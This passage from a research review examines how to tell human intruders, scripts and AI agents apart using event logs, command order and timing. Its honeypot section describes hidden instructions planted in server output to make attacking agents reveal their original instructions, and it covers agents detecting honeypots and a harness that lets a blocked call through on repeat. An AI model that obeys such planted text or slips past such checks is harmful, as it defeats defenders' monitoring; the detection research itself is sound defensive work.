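They tested seven openly available language models on 12 types of task that required between 2 and 50 tool calls. The tools performed simple arithmetic and had uninformative names, so the models couldn't rely on prior knowledge of them. Average compliance ranged from 0.596 to 0.909. Rules about the overall order of calls were the weakest category for every model:

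| Model | Order checks passed | Correct answers | Overall compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 69% | 43% | 0.874 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 62% | 99% | 0.909 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 45% | 83% | 0.831 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 29% | 51% | 0.789 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 15% | 94% | 0.735 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 12% | 56% | 0.596 |
| Gemma-4-26B | 11% | 33% | 0.617 |

DeepSeek-V4-Pro nearly always got the right answer but seldom followed the prescribed order. Elkoussy and Perez suggest that many of the order violations were shortcuts, for example when a model sent several calls at once instead of one after another. No people attempted the same tasks, and people also skip or rearrange steps, so such shortcuts are not necessarily a mark of AI behavior.

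Compliance also depended on the harness. In one setup, when a call broke a rule, the harness blocked it and sent a warning, but let the call through if the model repeated it. This raised DeepSeek-V4-Flash's score from 0.596 to 0.867 without changing the model, although two of the seven models did slightly worse. The rules don't cover timing, and experts would have to write them by hand for real work.

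*MANTRA* (2026) also uses checks rather than a single correct sequence, because an agent can often complete a task in several valid ways. The checks cover required calls, forbidden calls and the order of calls that depend on each other. In one scenario, an employee requests a monitor that is already in stock, so any run that creates a purchase order fails.

*CXBench* (2026) applies order rules to customer service in regulated industries and uses a language model to judge requirements that fixed rules can't capture. Its log records whether each event came from the simulated customer, the agent or the surrounding software. The checker needs this information because the agent must not submit certain forms directly. It reads the source from the log rather than inferring it from the order of events. A victim's log of an intrusion usually doesn't record who or what produced each event.

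*Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) builds compact directly-follows models from agents' earlier runs, without requiring handwritten rules, and uses them to predict next steps and failures and to stop unpromising runs early. These models describe how agents usually behave, so a run that departs from them may reflect a failure, a new kind of task or a better solution.

### The reference-model problem

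All of these methods need a suitable model to compare against. Rehse and colleagues name the lack of models as one reason few organizations use conformance checking. In security, the most readily available model describes permitted work, which is the wrong reference for identifying an attacker.

Suppose a company requires approval before any change to a server, and the log shows an unapproved change. The cause could be a hurried employee, a faulty script, an AI agent or an intruder with a stolen password. If the recorded events are the same in all four cases, the traces have the same alignment and fitness. If an intruder obtained the approval by deception, the trace would have a fitness of 1.

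Macák, Václavek and colleagues (2022), in *Scenarios for Process-Aware Insider Attack Detection in Manufacturing*, similarly note that deviations from a factory process can have many causes. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Event Logs to Governed Action*, warn that the same event label can stand for routine progress in one organization and a violation in another. A model that one company has validated may therefore not work for another.

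To identify the operator, an analyst would need one reference model of human-driven intrusions and another of AI-orchestrated ones. None of the security and agent studies described here provides a validated model of either. Rodríguez and colleagues' hacker model comes closest for human-driven intrusions, but they tested it on only one further hacker. The 20 attacks in Balassone and colleagues' study could supply traces of AI-orchestrated intrusions, but they cover only one attacking AI model and mostly one harness.

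Even with both models, the analyst couldn't just choose the one with the higher fitness. The hacker model's precision was so low that it might fit an agent's trace almost as well as a person's. If the agent model were stricter, some agent traces would fit the hacker model better, and the analyst would label them human. To find out how often this happens, researchers would have to test both models on traces from known operators whose data they hadn't used to build either model.

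## What can the order of commands reveal about who or what issued them?

A fitness score doesn't measure how often each permitted route through a model is taken. A programmer whose first fix usually passes the tests and one who usually needs three attempts can both score 1 against the same model. Sequence analysis uses these frequencies. An analyst collects traces from each candidate, which might be a user or an AI model, and estimates how often one action follows another in each set. The analyst can then calculate which candidate would be more likely to produce a new trace.

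### Three ways to score a sequence

An n-gram is a run of n consecutive items. For example, someone who lists a folder, moves to another, lists that one and displays a file runs the Unix commands ⟨ls, cd, ls, cat⟩. This sequence contains three 2-grams (ls–cd, cd–ls and ls–cat) and two 3-grams. The simplest detector stores the set of all n-grams found in normal traces and counts how many in a new trace are not in that set. Longer n-grams capture more context but need far more data, since 100 distinct commands can form a million 3-grams and most will never occur in the training log.

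A Markov chain assigns a probability to each possible next command. In a first-order chain, this probability depends only on the current command, so the chain is a directly-follows graph with its counts converted to probabilities. Suppose two colleagues, Ana and Ben, share a computer, and their past sessions give these invented figures:

| Transition | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| ls → cd | 0.6 | 0.3 |
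| cd → ls | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| ls → cat | 0.2 | 0.5 |

If Ana and Ben start with ls equally often, the rest of ⟨ls, cd, ls, cat⟩ has a probability of 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.096 for Ana and 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.060 for Ben. The likelihood ratio is 0.096 ÷ 0.060 = 1.6, which is weak evidence for Ana. For ⟨ls, cd, ls, cd, ls⟩, the ratio is (0.6 × 0.8)² ÷ (0.3 × 0.4)² = 16. Every transition multiplies the ratio, so a long session can provide strong evidence even if each step provides little.

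A ratio of 16 means odds of 16 to 1 in Ana's favor only if she and Ben were equally likely to be typing in the first place. If Ben normally accounts for 99 of every 100 sessions, the odds become 16 to 99, and the chance that Ana typed the commands is about 14 percent. The calculation also assumes that one of them typed the commands. If a third colleague did, the ratio would still favor Ana or Ben.

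A recurrent neural network processes a sequence one event at a time and updates a numerical summary of the events so far. It predicts the next event from this summary, so an early command can affect a prediction many steps later. It usually needs more training data than a Markov chain, and an analyst can't trace its predictions to a short table of probabilities.

### From system calls to impostors

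Forrest, Hofmeyr and colleagues (1996) applied the n-gram idea to security in *A Sense of Self for Unix Processes*. They studied system calls, the requests a program makes to the operating system, for example to open a file. They recorded which calls normally occurred close together in programs such as sendmail, which delivers email. Several attacks on these programs produced combinations missing from that record.

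Their method detects when a program behaves unusually but doesn't identify the attacker. In *Why 6?* (2002), Tan and Maxion showed that such a detector can miss an unusual sequence longer than its window, because every shorter piece of the sequence may be familiar. Wagner and Soto showed in the same year that attackers could carry out some attacks using only normal-looking sequences of calls.

Schonlau, DuMouchel and colleagues (2001) studied people instead of programs in *Computer Intrusion: Detecting Masquerades*. They collected 15,000 Unix commands from each of 70 users. Fifty of them served as account owners, and the researchers inserted blocks of 100 commands from the other 20 into the owners' later records. Of the 5,000 test blocks, 231 came from these "masqueraders." The table shows how six methods performed, along with a seventh that Maxion and Townsend (2002) tested on the same data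 in *Masquerade Detection Using Truncated Command Lines*:

| Method | Uses order? | Impostor blocks detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-step Markov | Yes | 69.3% | 6.7% |
| Naive Bayes (Maxion and Townsend) | No | 61.5% | 1.3% |
| Multistep Markov | Yes | 49.3% | 3.2% |
| Next-command prediction | Yes | 41.1% | 2.7% |
| Rare commands | No | 39.4% | 1.4% |
| Sequence matching | Yes | 36.8% | 3.7% |
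| Compression | Yes | 34.2% | 5.0% |

The one-step Markov method found the most impostors, but it raised about 320 false alarms for 160 correct ones because genuine blocks were far more common. Naive Bayes, which considers only how often each user runs each command, raised about 62 false alarms for 142 correct ones. At low false-alarm rates, the two methods that ignored order did best.

The recording method probably made the order of commands less informative. The data came from Unix process accounting, which records a program when it ends rather than when it starts, includes commands launched by scripts, and saved only command names. Maxion (2003) later used a different dataset with complete command lines, including options and file names, and detected 82 percent of impostors with a small increase in false alarms. The impostors in Schonlau and colleagues' data were ordinary users doing their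 own work, which is easier to stage than a real intrusion, so the experiment tested whether commands can distinguish one person from another.

*DeepLog* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2017) used a recurrent network to predict the next log message from the previous ten. It raised an alarm if the actual message was not among the nine most likely. On logs from a distributed file system, about 95 percent of its alarms were correct, and it found 96 percent of the abnormal sessions.

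In *A Critical Review of Common Log Data Sets Used for Evaluation of Sequence-based Anomaly Detection Techniques*, Landauer, Skopik and Wurzenberger (2023) examined the logs that researchers commonly use for such tests, including the one from the storage system. They found that most of the anomalies had little to do with order, and that simple methods could also achieve high detection rates. A high score from a sequence method is therefore good evidence about order only if a method that just counts events scores lower on the same data.

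### Identifying the model behind an attacking agent

In *Trace*, Ediga and Chattopadhyay (2026) identified the AI model behind a penetration-testing agent from the shell commands the agent ran on a honeypot. They named the correct model family in 98 percent of sessions, according to *Say Shibboleth* (Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues, 2026). Random guessing among the seven families would be right about 14 percent of the time.

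One model represented each family, and every session used the same scenario, which resembled a hacking competition. The training and test sessions came from the same distribution. The classifier may have learned how each model approaches that challenge, and its accuracy on a different target is unknown. Shell commands also differ in options, file names and formatting, so the 98 percent figure doesn't show how much the order of commands contributed.

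Pasquini and colleagues tested a wider range of attackers, running 15 models in several harnesses on seven kinds of task, each worded five ways. The agents attacked decoy services that required information from them before granting their requests. One decoy, a tool server, required the caller to name its model before a session could open. It then required pieces of writing, such as a log entry, before releasing what looked like valuable credentials. A second decoy imitated a desk for approving technical changes, and a third was a remote-login server.

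| Evidence used to name the model | Tool server | Change desk | Remote login |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the agent gave | 88% | 90% | 84% |
| Its writing alone | 36–45% | 51–54% | None collected |
| Both | 90–91% | 92% | – |

The ranges include tests where the classifier had no training examples from one harness or one kind of task. Using writing alone, the classifier was far more accurate than random guessing, which would be right about 7 percent of the time, but most of its accuracy came from the names. Accuracy also varied by model, from 79 percent for Hy3 to 100 percent for Grok-4.6.

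The writing classifier does not test command order. Its n-grams are runs of two to five characters within words, and it averages the results over everything the agent wrote, so shuffling the agent's messages would not change the answer. Order matters only when an agent gives several names, which is common because agents often try the names of retired models first. Pasquini and colleagues identified the right model in 89 percent of runs by taking the first name that was neither a placeholder nor on a list of commonly borrowed names, compared with 76 percent by taking the very first name. The remote-login decoy also recorded the agents' shell commands, but the researchers have not yet used them to identify models.

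In a separate experiment, they told six models to give a false name. The accuracy of the stated names fell from 95 to 8 percent, while the writing classifier's accuracy fell only from 81 to 77 percent. This test was easier for the classifier than the main experiment because it used a single task and the classifier had earlier examples from every model and harness. Still, this suggests that a model's writing style is harder to disguise than its name.

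The 92 percent accuracy for harnesses comes from another decoy, which was tested with four harnesses and six models. Fixed rules classified each run by how the harness altered credentials before the model read them, what it did when a request took too long, and whether it ran several tool calls at once. The model's choice of next step mostly adds noise to these signals. Firm rules correctly identified the harness in 44 percent of runs, and weaker indications did so in another 47 percent. The model Claude Opus 5 ran only in Claude Code, so its effect can't be separated from that of the harness.

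Pasquini and colleagues found that an agent's behavior depended much less on the harness than on the model. In Liu and colleagues' study of coding agents, every model's graph was larger in OpenHands than in SWE-agent. The two studies measured different things, which may explain why their results seem to conflict. A harness can make an agent take more steps without changing how the agent writes a log entry. A classifier based on command order would therefore probably be more sensitive to the harness than a classifier based on prose.

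*Agent trajectories as programs* (2026) compares ten coding agents on harmless work and finds that their problem-solving procedures identify them. Similar models behaved more alike, and models trained on another model's outputs behaved more like that model. These similarities could make it harder to identify the exact model.

### Naming a model is not the same as detecting an agent

Every attack in *Trace* and *Say Shibboleth* came from an AI agent. A classifier whose only labels are AI models would attribute a human intruder's session to whichever model it most resembled. Even a correct model name would not show who chose the steps, because a person may have pasted in the model's commands.

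Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues (2026), in *Known By Their Actions*, make this division explicit. They identify the model behind a browsing agent from its actions on a website, assuming that the website's operator has already established that the visitor is automated. They also test whether a classifier can label an unfamiliar agent as unknown instead of assigning it to a known group. An investigator would need that option because attackers can use new or modified models.

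Two studies of web browsing do include people. *FP-Agent* (2026) compares human users with seven AI browsing agents on booking a flight, shopping and using a forum. Typing, scrolling and mouse movements distinguished the agents from the people and from one another. *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?* (2026) uses three classes: people, scripts and AI agents. The human data came from people solving CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to keep out bots. The agent sessions were also real, but the researchers generated the script data from assumed distributions, so the results for scripts depend on those assumptions.

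| Study | Question | Main evidence | Are people a class? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schonlau and colleagues | Is this the account's owner? | Unix command names | Yes, but none were attackers |
| Ediga and Chattopadhyay | Which model family drives this agent? | Shell commands | No |
| Pasquini and colleagues | Which model and harness? | Stated names, writing, harness behavior | No |
| Lugoloobi and colleagues | Which model drives this browsing agent? | Actions on web pages | No |
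| *FP-Agent* | A person, or which browsing agent? | Typing, scrolling, mouse movements | Yes, on ordinary tasks |
| *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?* | A person, a script or an agent? | Mouse movements and other browser behavior | Yes, solving CAPTCHAs |

None of these studies trains a classifier on both human attackers and attacking agents. The browser results don't show whether such a classifier would work, because an intruder working through a command line leaves no mouse movements on the victim's server.

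### People and agents on the same task

Some experiments have recorded both humans and AI agents without building a classifier. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025) had ten professionals and several AI agents test the same university network of about 8,000 machines. The researchers recorded everything the professionals typed in the terminal and the resulting output. They ran their own harness, ARTEMIS, in two configurations with different models.

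The professionals and ARTEMIS followed a similar cycle of scanning, choosing a target, probing it, exploiting a weakness and starting again. They differed most clearly after a promising scan result, when ARTEMIS immediately started another agent to investigate. It had up to eight agents running at once. One professional noted a vulnerable directory server and never went back to it. The best professionals were more likely to use a weakness to get further into the network, whereas ARTEMIS tended to report it and move on.

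This parallel work could easily distort a sequence model. If the log mixes commands from several agents, consecutive entries may belong to unrelated tasks, and a Markov chain will count the switches between tasks as part of the attacker's usual order of commands. Separating the agents first would avoid the problem, but that may not be possible from a victim's log. People can produce a milder version of this pattern by running a long scan in the background while they work on something else.

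The recordings would also be difficult to turn into a fair training set. The researchers asked the professionals to type notes about their reasoning into the terminal, and a classifier could learn to tell them from ARTEMIS by those notes. The professionals also did some of their work in a graphical browser, which a shell log would miss, while ARTEMIS had trouble with graphical interfaces. Lin, Jones and colleagues write that the sample is too small for meaningful statistical tests. They keep the participants' recordings on access-controlled servers and plan to delete them after a set period.

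*Humans vs. Machines* (Doria, De Rosa and colleagues, 2026) more directly compares the order of human and AI actions in reverse engineering, which means working out what a program does without its source code. Nine AI models attempted two exercises, five times each, that people had already done in an earlier study. The researchers sorted each action into one of five categories: getting an overview, inspecting data, tracing connections, reading code, and renaming or annotating it. They then built one first-order Markov chain for the best-performing people and another for the best-performing agents.

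The largest difference came after an action that gave an overview, when the probability of reading code next was 0.81 higher for the agents than for people. People spent more time annotating the code and returning to parts they had already seen. The agents jumped around the program, collected a lot of code and seldom looked at the same part again, perhaps because the code they had read stayed in the model's input.

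Doria and colleagues describe this comparison as a source of hypotheses, though a difference that large would be useful for classification if it held up elsewhere. They chose the best traces from each group, so weaker agents and less skilled people could look different. The people also worked in a graphical program while the agents called tools, which could affect which actions were recorded. The agents retrieved less code when the researchers gave them code that was easier to understand, so the pattern partly depends on the tools. Agents do sometimes go back, as the loops in Liu and colleagues' failed runs show.

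The target also limits the order in which any attacker can act. *Evaluating Generalization Mechanisms in Autonomous Cyber Attack Agents* (2026) includes a simulated attacker that picks randomly from the actions available at each moment. Its early steps were still mostly scanning and discovery, because it couldn't exploit a service or copy data before finding them. A log that moves from scanning to exploitation to data theft is therefore poor evidence of planning by a person or an AI. To distinguish between operators, a classifier has to use the choices they made when several next steps were possible.

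Hacking competitions seem likely to include both human and AI attackers, but they may not record the two in comparable ways. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (Tang, Janis and colleagues, 2026) studied 41 participants in a 24-hour university contest. It also tested four autonomous agent systems, each with three models, on the same 17 challenges, and the best of the 12 combinations would have placed second overall. But the study's human record consists of 2,299 messages exchanged with an AI assistant, which can't be compared step by step with an agent's commands.

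The messages also show that the two groups overlapped. As the contest went on, teams gave the assistant more of the work, and some gave it entire tasks. A team could therefore start with a person choosing each step and end with the AI choosing most of them. Labeling the whole session "human" would train a classifier to treat some AI-directed sequences as typical of people.

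## What can the time between steps reveal?

A Markov chain gives the sequence ⟨ls, cd, ls, cat⟩ the same probability whether the four commands took two seconds or two hours. Timing analysis uses the time between steps, on the premise that people need time to read and type while programs don't. But the gap between two recorded actions also includes delays unrelated to the operator, and AI agents have delays of their own.

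### Where the delays come from

A person at a command line waits for a command to finish, reads the output, decides what to do and types the next command. Reading and typing usually take several seconds, but the time varies a lot because a one-line confirmation is quicker to read than a page of errors. Interruptions and breaks add a few gaps of minutes or hours.

A script can start each step as soon as the previous one finishes, because its choices are already fixed. Some scripts instead wait a fixed time between steps, which makes the gaps nearly equal, though a slow network or a busy computer can still cause small differences.

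An AI agent waits for its model to write each reply. A reply takes longer if the provider's servers are busy or if the model writes a lot of reasoning first. If one reply contains several tool calls, the agent runs them in a quick burst and then waits again. Some harnesses also pause for a person's approval.

The time that a command takes to run can hide all of these differences, as some invented figures show:

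| Operator | Time to choose and enter the next command | Gap after a 1-second command | Gap after a 10-minute scan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Script | 0 s | 1 s | 600 s |
| AI agent | 4 s | 5 s | 604 s |
| Person | 13 s | 14 s | 613 s |

After the short command, the person's gap is almost three times as long as the agent's. After the scan, the two gaps differ by less than 2 percent. An analyst can subtract the scan's duration from them only if the log records when each command ended.

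The company that serves the model can separate the delays somewhat better. It knows when it finished each reply and when the next request arrived, so it can exclude the model's response time. The remaining time still combines the tool's running time with any time a person spent reading or approving.

### Measuring how regular the gaps are

Analysts usually start with the mean gap and the standard deviation, which measures how widely the gaps spread around the mean. To calculate the standard deviation, they average the squared distances from the mean and take the square root. Dividing it by the mean gives the coefficient of variation:

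coefficient of variation = standard deviation ÷ mean

Two invented sets of gaps, in seconds, show what it measures:

| Gaps | Mean | Standard deviation | Coefficient of variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0, 2.0, 2.1, 1.9 | 2.0 | 0.07 | about 0.04 |
| 1, 1, 2, 36 | 10 | 15 | about 1.5 |

The first set looks like a timer produced it. The second has three short gaps and one long one, so its mean of 10 seconds isn't close to any of them.

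The coefficient of variation measures how regular the gaps are, whatever their average length. If every gap in the first set were ten times as long, the mean would rise to 20 seconds but the coefficient would stay the same. An analyst needs both the mean and the coefficient to describe a trace as "fast and regular" or "slow and irregular". Stertz and colleagues added temporal profiles to conformance checking. These profiles also use the mean and standard deviation, but to judge one gap at a time.

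A single gap can strongly affect the coefficient. Without the 36-second pause, the second set's coefficient falls from 1.5 to about 0.35. The coefficient also ignores the order of the gaps, so a trace that strictly alternates short and long gaps scores the same as one with the same gaps in random order.

### Entropy tests on chat bots

Entropy measures how unpredictable the gaps are, and one version of it takes their order into account. The analyst first sorts the gaps into bins, such as "short" and "long", and finds the share p of gaps in each bin:

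entropy = −Σ p × log₂ p

The entropy is 0 if every gap falls into the same bin, and 1 bit if half are short and half are long. It is still 1 bit if short and long gaps strictly alternate, even though the next gap is then predictable from the last.

Conditional entropy corrects for this by measuring how uncertain the next gap is once the analyst knows the previous one. It equals the entropy of pairs of consecutive gaps minus the entropy of single gaps. The alternating sequence contains only two kinds of pair, short–long and long–short, in equal numbers, so the pairs have an entropy of 1 bit and the conditional entropy is 1 − 1 = 0. If a coin toss decided each gap, all four kinds of pair would be equally common, and the conditional entropy would be 2 − 1 = 1 bit.

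In *Measurement and Classification of Humans and Bots in Internet Chat*, Gianvecchio, Xie and colleagues used both measures to tell people from spam bots in Yahoo! chat rooms. They collected 1,440 hours of chat from August and November 2007 and spent about 100 hours reading it to label each user as a person, a bot or unclear. The labeled logs contained 342,696 messages from people and 87,049 from bots.

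Looking further back than one gap can reveal longer patterns, but in a short log most long sequences occur only once, which makes the next gap look perfectly predictable even if it is random. Gianvecchio and colleagues therefore added a penalty to the conditional entropy, equal to the share of sequences that occur only once multiplied by the entropy of single gaps. They calculated this corrected value for sequences of different lengths and used the lowest.

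They needed no examples of bots to set the cutoffs. They scored people's messages in batches and placed each cutoff so that about 1 percent of the human scores fell below it. Any batch with a lower score counted as a bot. The table shows how many batches of 100 messages each timing test classed as coming from a bot, with the two months combined:

| Sender | What set the timing | Entropy | Corrected conditional entropy |
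|---|---|---|---|
| Periodic bots | A fixed timer | 172 of 172 | 172 of 172 |
| Random bots | A random timer | 177 of 177 | 158 of 177 |
| Replay bots | Mostly a fixed timer | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 |
| Responder bots | Keywords in other users' messages | 1 of 30 | 4 of 30 |
| People (false alarms) | – | 7 of 1,713 | 11 of 1,713 |

Random timers made bots harder to detect, but less so than one might expect. Some of the random bots waited 40, 64 or 88 seconds, and others waited between 45 and 125 seconds. If every option was equally likely, the coefficients of variation were only about 0.31 and 0.27. People's gaps were much more uneven, with many short ones and a few very long ones.

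Responder bots' timing mostly looked human because each bot message was triggered by a person's message, so the gaps between messages followed the rhythm of human conversation. The corrected conditional entropy of message lengths, however, detected all 30 batches because the bots built their messages from templates.

In *Humans and Bots in Internet Chat* (2011), Gianvecchio, Xie and colleagues later used chat logs from October 2008 to test a more advanced responder bot with over 11,000 rules. The two timing tests detected 0 and 4 percent of its batches. The researchers also simulated a bot that combined a responder's timing with messages copied from people. The timing tests detected 3 and 13 percent of its batches, and the message-length tests detected none. A classifier based on the words in the messages could still detect both bots after training on examples.

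An AI agent works more like a responder bot than a timer bot, since each step waits for the result of the last one. But during an intrusion those results usually come from a computer, so the gaps between the agent's steps would partly follow the target's response times instead of a person's. The chat results don't show whether an entropy test would detect the difference. The tests also used 100 messages at a time, and many agent runs are much shorter. For example, Valente's coding agent fixed each bug in six to eight tool calls.

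Gianvecchio and colleagues labeled users as human if their replies seemed too intelligent for the AI of the time. This method would be hard to repeat today because current language models would easily meet that standard.

### A honeypot that combined speed with embedded prompts

In *LLM Agent Honeypot*, Reworr and Volkov (2025) of the AI safety organization Palisade Research looked for AI agents among real attackers. They set up a decoy remote-login server reachable at ten network addresses in several countries. Over about three months, up to January 2025, it recorded 8,130,731 interactions and detected 8 possible AI agents.

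The server's welcome message, the output of common commands and some files contained hidden instructions for language models. An ordinary script would ignore them, while an agent might follow them. If an attacker obeyed the first instruction, the server sent a question designed to reveal the agent's original instructions.

A person could also read the embedded prompt and respond to it, so Reworr and Volkov used response time as a second check. In their own tests, agents running on GPT-4o typically replied within 1.7 seconds, while human testers needed several seconds to read and type. Responding to the prompt was therefore evidence against a script, and doing so within about 1.7 seconds was also evidence against a person.

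The speed test could not have identified AI agents on its own, because most of the ordinary bots that attacked the server also responded in under 1.7 seconds. Without the prompts, it would have wrongly flagged an enormous number of bots along with the handful of suspected agents.

In one of the two sessions that Reworr and Volkov describe in detail, the attacker followed an embedded instruction and had a median response time of 1.7 seconds, although the server failed to obtain the agent's original instructions. In the other, the attacker also responded to the prompts but often waited more than ten seconds between commands. Reworr and Volkov thought this attacker was probably a person who happened to comply, but they could not rule out a slow agent. A person relaying text between the server and a chatbot could also have produced the same record.

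Nobody confirmed who or what was behind any of the eight detections, so the honeypot's error rate is unknown. Eight detections in 8.1 million interactions also don't mean that one attacker in a million was an AI agent, because a single bot may account for thousands of interactions by trying different passwords.

The 1.7-second cutoff is also specific to the agents that Reworr and Volkov tested. Valente's coding agent averaged about 3 seconds per tool call in its 18-second run, and the blocks of commands in the Sysdig intrusion started 8 to 22 seconds apart. The honeypot's rule would classify agents at either pace as human.

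Later work has mainly changed the bait. According to Pasquini and colleagues, developers increasingly train models and build harnesses to resist embedded prompts, which weakens the check that separated agents from scripts. AgentSnare, a newer honeypot, adds fake files and services during an attack based on what the agent has already done. Another, AgentTrap, gives the agent a series of false responses that build on each other. Pasquini and colleagues' own decoys can expose an agent even if it doesn't obey a hidden instruction.

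Honeypots may also miss some of the most capable agents. Pasquini and colleagues cite an experiment in which a penetration-testing agent correctly identified open-source honeypots in 97 percent of cases when its prompt described what to look for, and in 19 percent when it didn't. The number of agents caught in honeypots could therefore fall even as attackers use more agents.

### Typing, scrolling and clicking in a browser

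Websites can record much finer timing than a login server, down to individual key presses. *FP-Agent*, from May 2026, compares seven browsing agents with 56 university students on a purpose-built website. The agents were Atlas, ChatGPT Agent, Claude for Chrome, Comet, Manus, Browser Use and Skyvern. Each agent completed about 1,000 trials, and the students contributed 546 sessions in total.

The researchers trained a classifier to attribute each session to a person or to one of the seven agents, and measured its accuracy with the F1 score. Using only typing, scrolling and mouse behavior, the classifier scored 0.9994. Using technical details of the browser instead, such as screen size and fonts, it scored only 0.82, because several agents looked identical when they ran on the same computer.

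Three of the agents pasted text into forms instead of typing it. Claude normally filled fields directly, and when the researchers told it to type, it left less than a millisecond between keys. Manus averaged 1.4 milliseconds, Browser Use 5.3 and Skyvern 9.5. The students typed much more slowly and less evenly, and they often pressed the next key before releasing the previous one.

Mouse activity distinguished the agents from people just as clearly. The agents' pointers jumped straight to where they clicked, while people's pointers followed a continuous path. The agents also scrolled in jumps. People generally scrolled for longer and more variable periods, although ChatGPT Agent scrolled for longer than people on average.

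Most of these differences come from the agent's software, not from how its model makes decisions. Skyvern's code, for example, sets a delay of 10 milliseconds between keys. Browser Use's code sets 18 milliseconds, but the website recorded 5.3, probably because the browser held back some key presses and processed them together. The recorded time between steps can therefore differ from the delay the operator's software used.

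The near-perfect score also depended on training the classifier on the same tasks it was tested on. When the researchers trained it on two tasks and tested it on the third, the F1 score from behavior alone fell to 0.80 for the forum, 0.74 for shopping and 0.63 for booking a flight. Adding the browser details raised these scores to between 0.93 and 0.97.

The classifier needed about three minutes of behavior to reach its best performance, or about one minute when it also used the browser details. Most agents finished a task within three minutes, so a website that relied on behavior alone might not be able to classify a visitor with confidence until the session was nearly over.

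### Can tempo identify the model?

*Known By Their Actions* (2026) tests whether timing differs between models running in the same harness. The researchers had 14 models answer questions using Wikipedia and choose products on Amazon. They recorded every click, scroll, key press and page change, and calculated 41 features for each session.

Timing was the strongest signal, ahead of what the model clicked or pressed. On one question set, the most useful features included the standard deviation of the gaps between steps, the average time between clicks and the delay before the first action.

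The classifier reached an F1 of 0.96 for the easiest model on one task, but its average over all 14 models, known as the macro-F1, was between 0.73 and 0.79 depending on the task. Random guessing would score about 0.07. Accuracy rose slowly as the classifier saw more of a session:

| Events observed | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| 5 | 0.12 |
| 10 | 0.27 |
| 20 | 0.29 |
| 50 | 0.56 |
| 100 | 0.72 |
| Whole session | 0.75 |

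Every key press counts as an event, so a hundred events represent fewer than a hundred decisions. Typing a single search query could produce 20 events. In a log of shell commands, where one event may be a complete command, a hundred events would represent far more work by the agent.

Changing the harness ruined the result. The researchers ran six of the models in a second harness and trained a classifier on each:

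| Training data | Tested on | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| One harness | The same harness | 0.80–0.83 |
| One harness | The other harness | 0.10–0.21 |
| Both harnesses | Either harness | 0.74–0.81 |

With six models, guessing would score about 0.17, so a classifier trained on one harness was close to useless on the other. Scores also fell sharply when the website changed. Training on Wikipedia and testing on Amazon, or the reverse, gave a macro-F1 of 0.26 to 0.30 across all 14 models. The classifier had learned each model's timing in a specific harness and on a specific site.

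Random delays between actions weakened a classifier trained on normal sessions, and retraining it on delayed sessions largely restored its performance.

Some of the timing may reflect the computers running the models rather than the models themselves. The researchers ran nine of the models on their own hardware and reached the other five over the internet. To test the effect of the serving program, they ran three models on two such programs. A classifier that used only timing scored 0.85 and 0.80 when moved between them, so the serving program explains little of the result. They did not vary the hardware or the location of the servers. An attacker's agent could use any provider, and its response times could change from hour to hour with the provider's workload.

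### How people compare on timing alone

The experiment with 14 models included only agent sessions, and *FP-Agent* combines timing with other behavior. In *Whose Agent Are You?*, Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2026) instead isolated request timing in a test that included people, agents and scripts. They sent six web agents through seven test pages 30 times each and had 30 people visit the same pages. They also ran three traditional web crawlers, which are scripts that follow links and download pages.

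Using only features such as the gaps between page requests, their classifier put 85.7 percent of complete sessions in the right one of ten classes. Its F1 scores varied widely:

| Source of the session | F1 from request timing |
|---|---|
| Three crawlers | 0.98–1.00 |
| ChatGPT | 0.95 |
| Claude | 0.90 |
| Gemini | 0.90 |
| Skyvern | 0.79 |
| Browser Use | 0.75 |
| AutoGen | 0.72 |
| People | 0.54 |

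People were the hardest class to recognize, but they should have been the easiest if slow timing clearly set them apart. The figure is imprecise because it comes from only 30 human sessions. The classifier also had to choose among six agents, so it may have confused people with one or two of them and not with agents in general.

Timing was much less useful early in a session. After the first few requests, the average F1 was about 0.3, because the classifier needed more gaps between requests to estimate their rhythm. Adding clicks, key presses and mouse movements raised accuracy to 100 percent for complete sessions from people and agents.

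*FP-Agent*, *Known By Their Actions* and *Whose Agent Are You?* all measured ordinary web browsing, and none tested its classifier on intrusions. A server that receives complete commands has no record of mouse movements and often none of individual key presses. The time between steps also depends partly on page loading in a browsing session, but on the length of scans and file transfers in an intrusion. The effect of the harness is a particular concern because a defender would rarely have examples from an attacker's custom harness.

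### Are agents fast but irregular?

Some security practitioners think agents can be recognized by their timing. *Fingerprinting AI Attacks* (Ballmer, 2026), a blog post for the security company LimaCharlie, describes an agent as faster than a person but slower than a script. According to the post, a script runs at perfectly regular intervals, while an agent acts at machine speed but pauses irregularly to evaluate what it found.

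The explanation is plausible, since the length of a model's reply varies from step to step. But Ballmer gives no measurements, and the agents that Kang and colleagues tested differed in their timing. ChatGPT sent requests in short bursts with long pauses, and seven of its 30 runs took about 700 seconds, much longer than the rest. Claude was fast and consistent, Gemini was slow but even, and Browser Use was fast, though its speed varied from one run to the next. A detector that looked for irregular bursts might therefore catch ChatGPT but miss Claude.

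Netwrix's *System logs* (2026), a blog post by another security company, argues the opposite. It describes similar signs, such as an agent retrying a failed command with corrected syntax almost at once, but argues that a well-written script could produce all of them. Its examples are common tools that both security testers and attackers use. The scanner Nmap sends requests at a steady rate, and sqlmap, which tests databases for weaknesses, tries variations until one works. Netwrix reports that some practitioners see no reliable way to tell an agent from other automation without knowing which program launched each command. Even that record doesn't help if the harness runs on the attacker's machine.

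Netwrix presents no data either, and both companies sell products that fit their arguments. LimaCharlie offers the kind of detailed monitoring that Ballmer recommends. Netwrix's tool flags unauthorized changes regardless of who made them, so it doesn't depend on the distinction that Netwrix calls unreliable.

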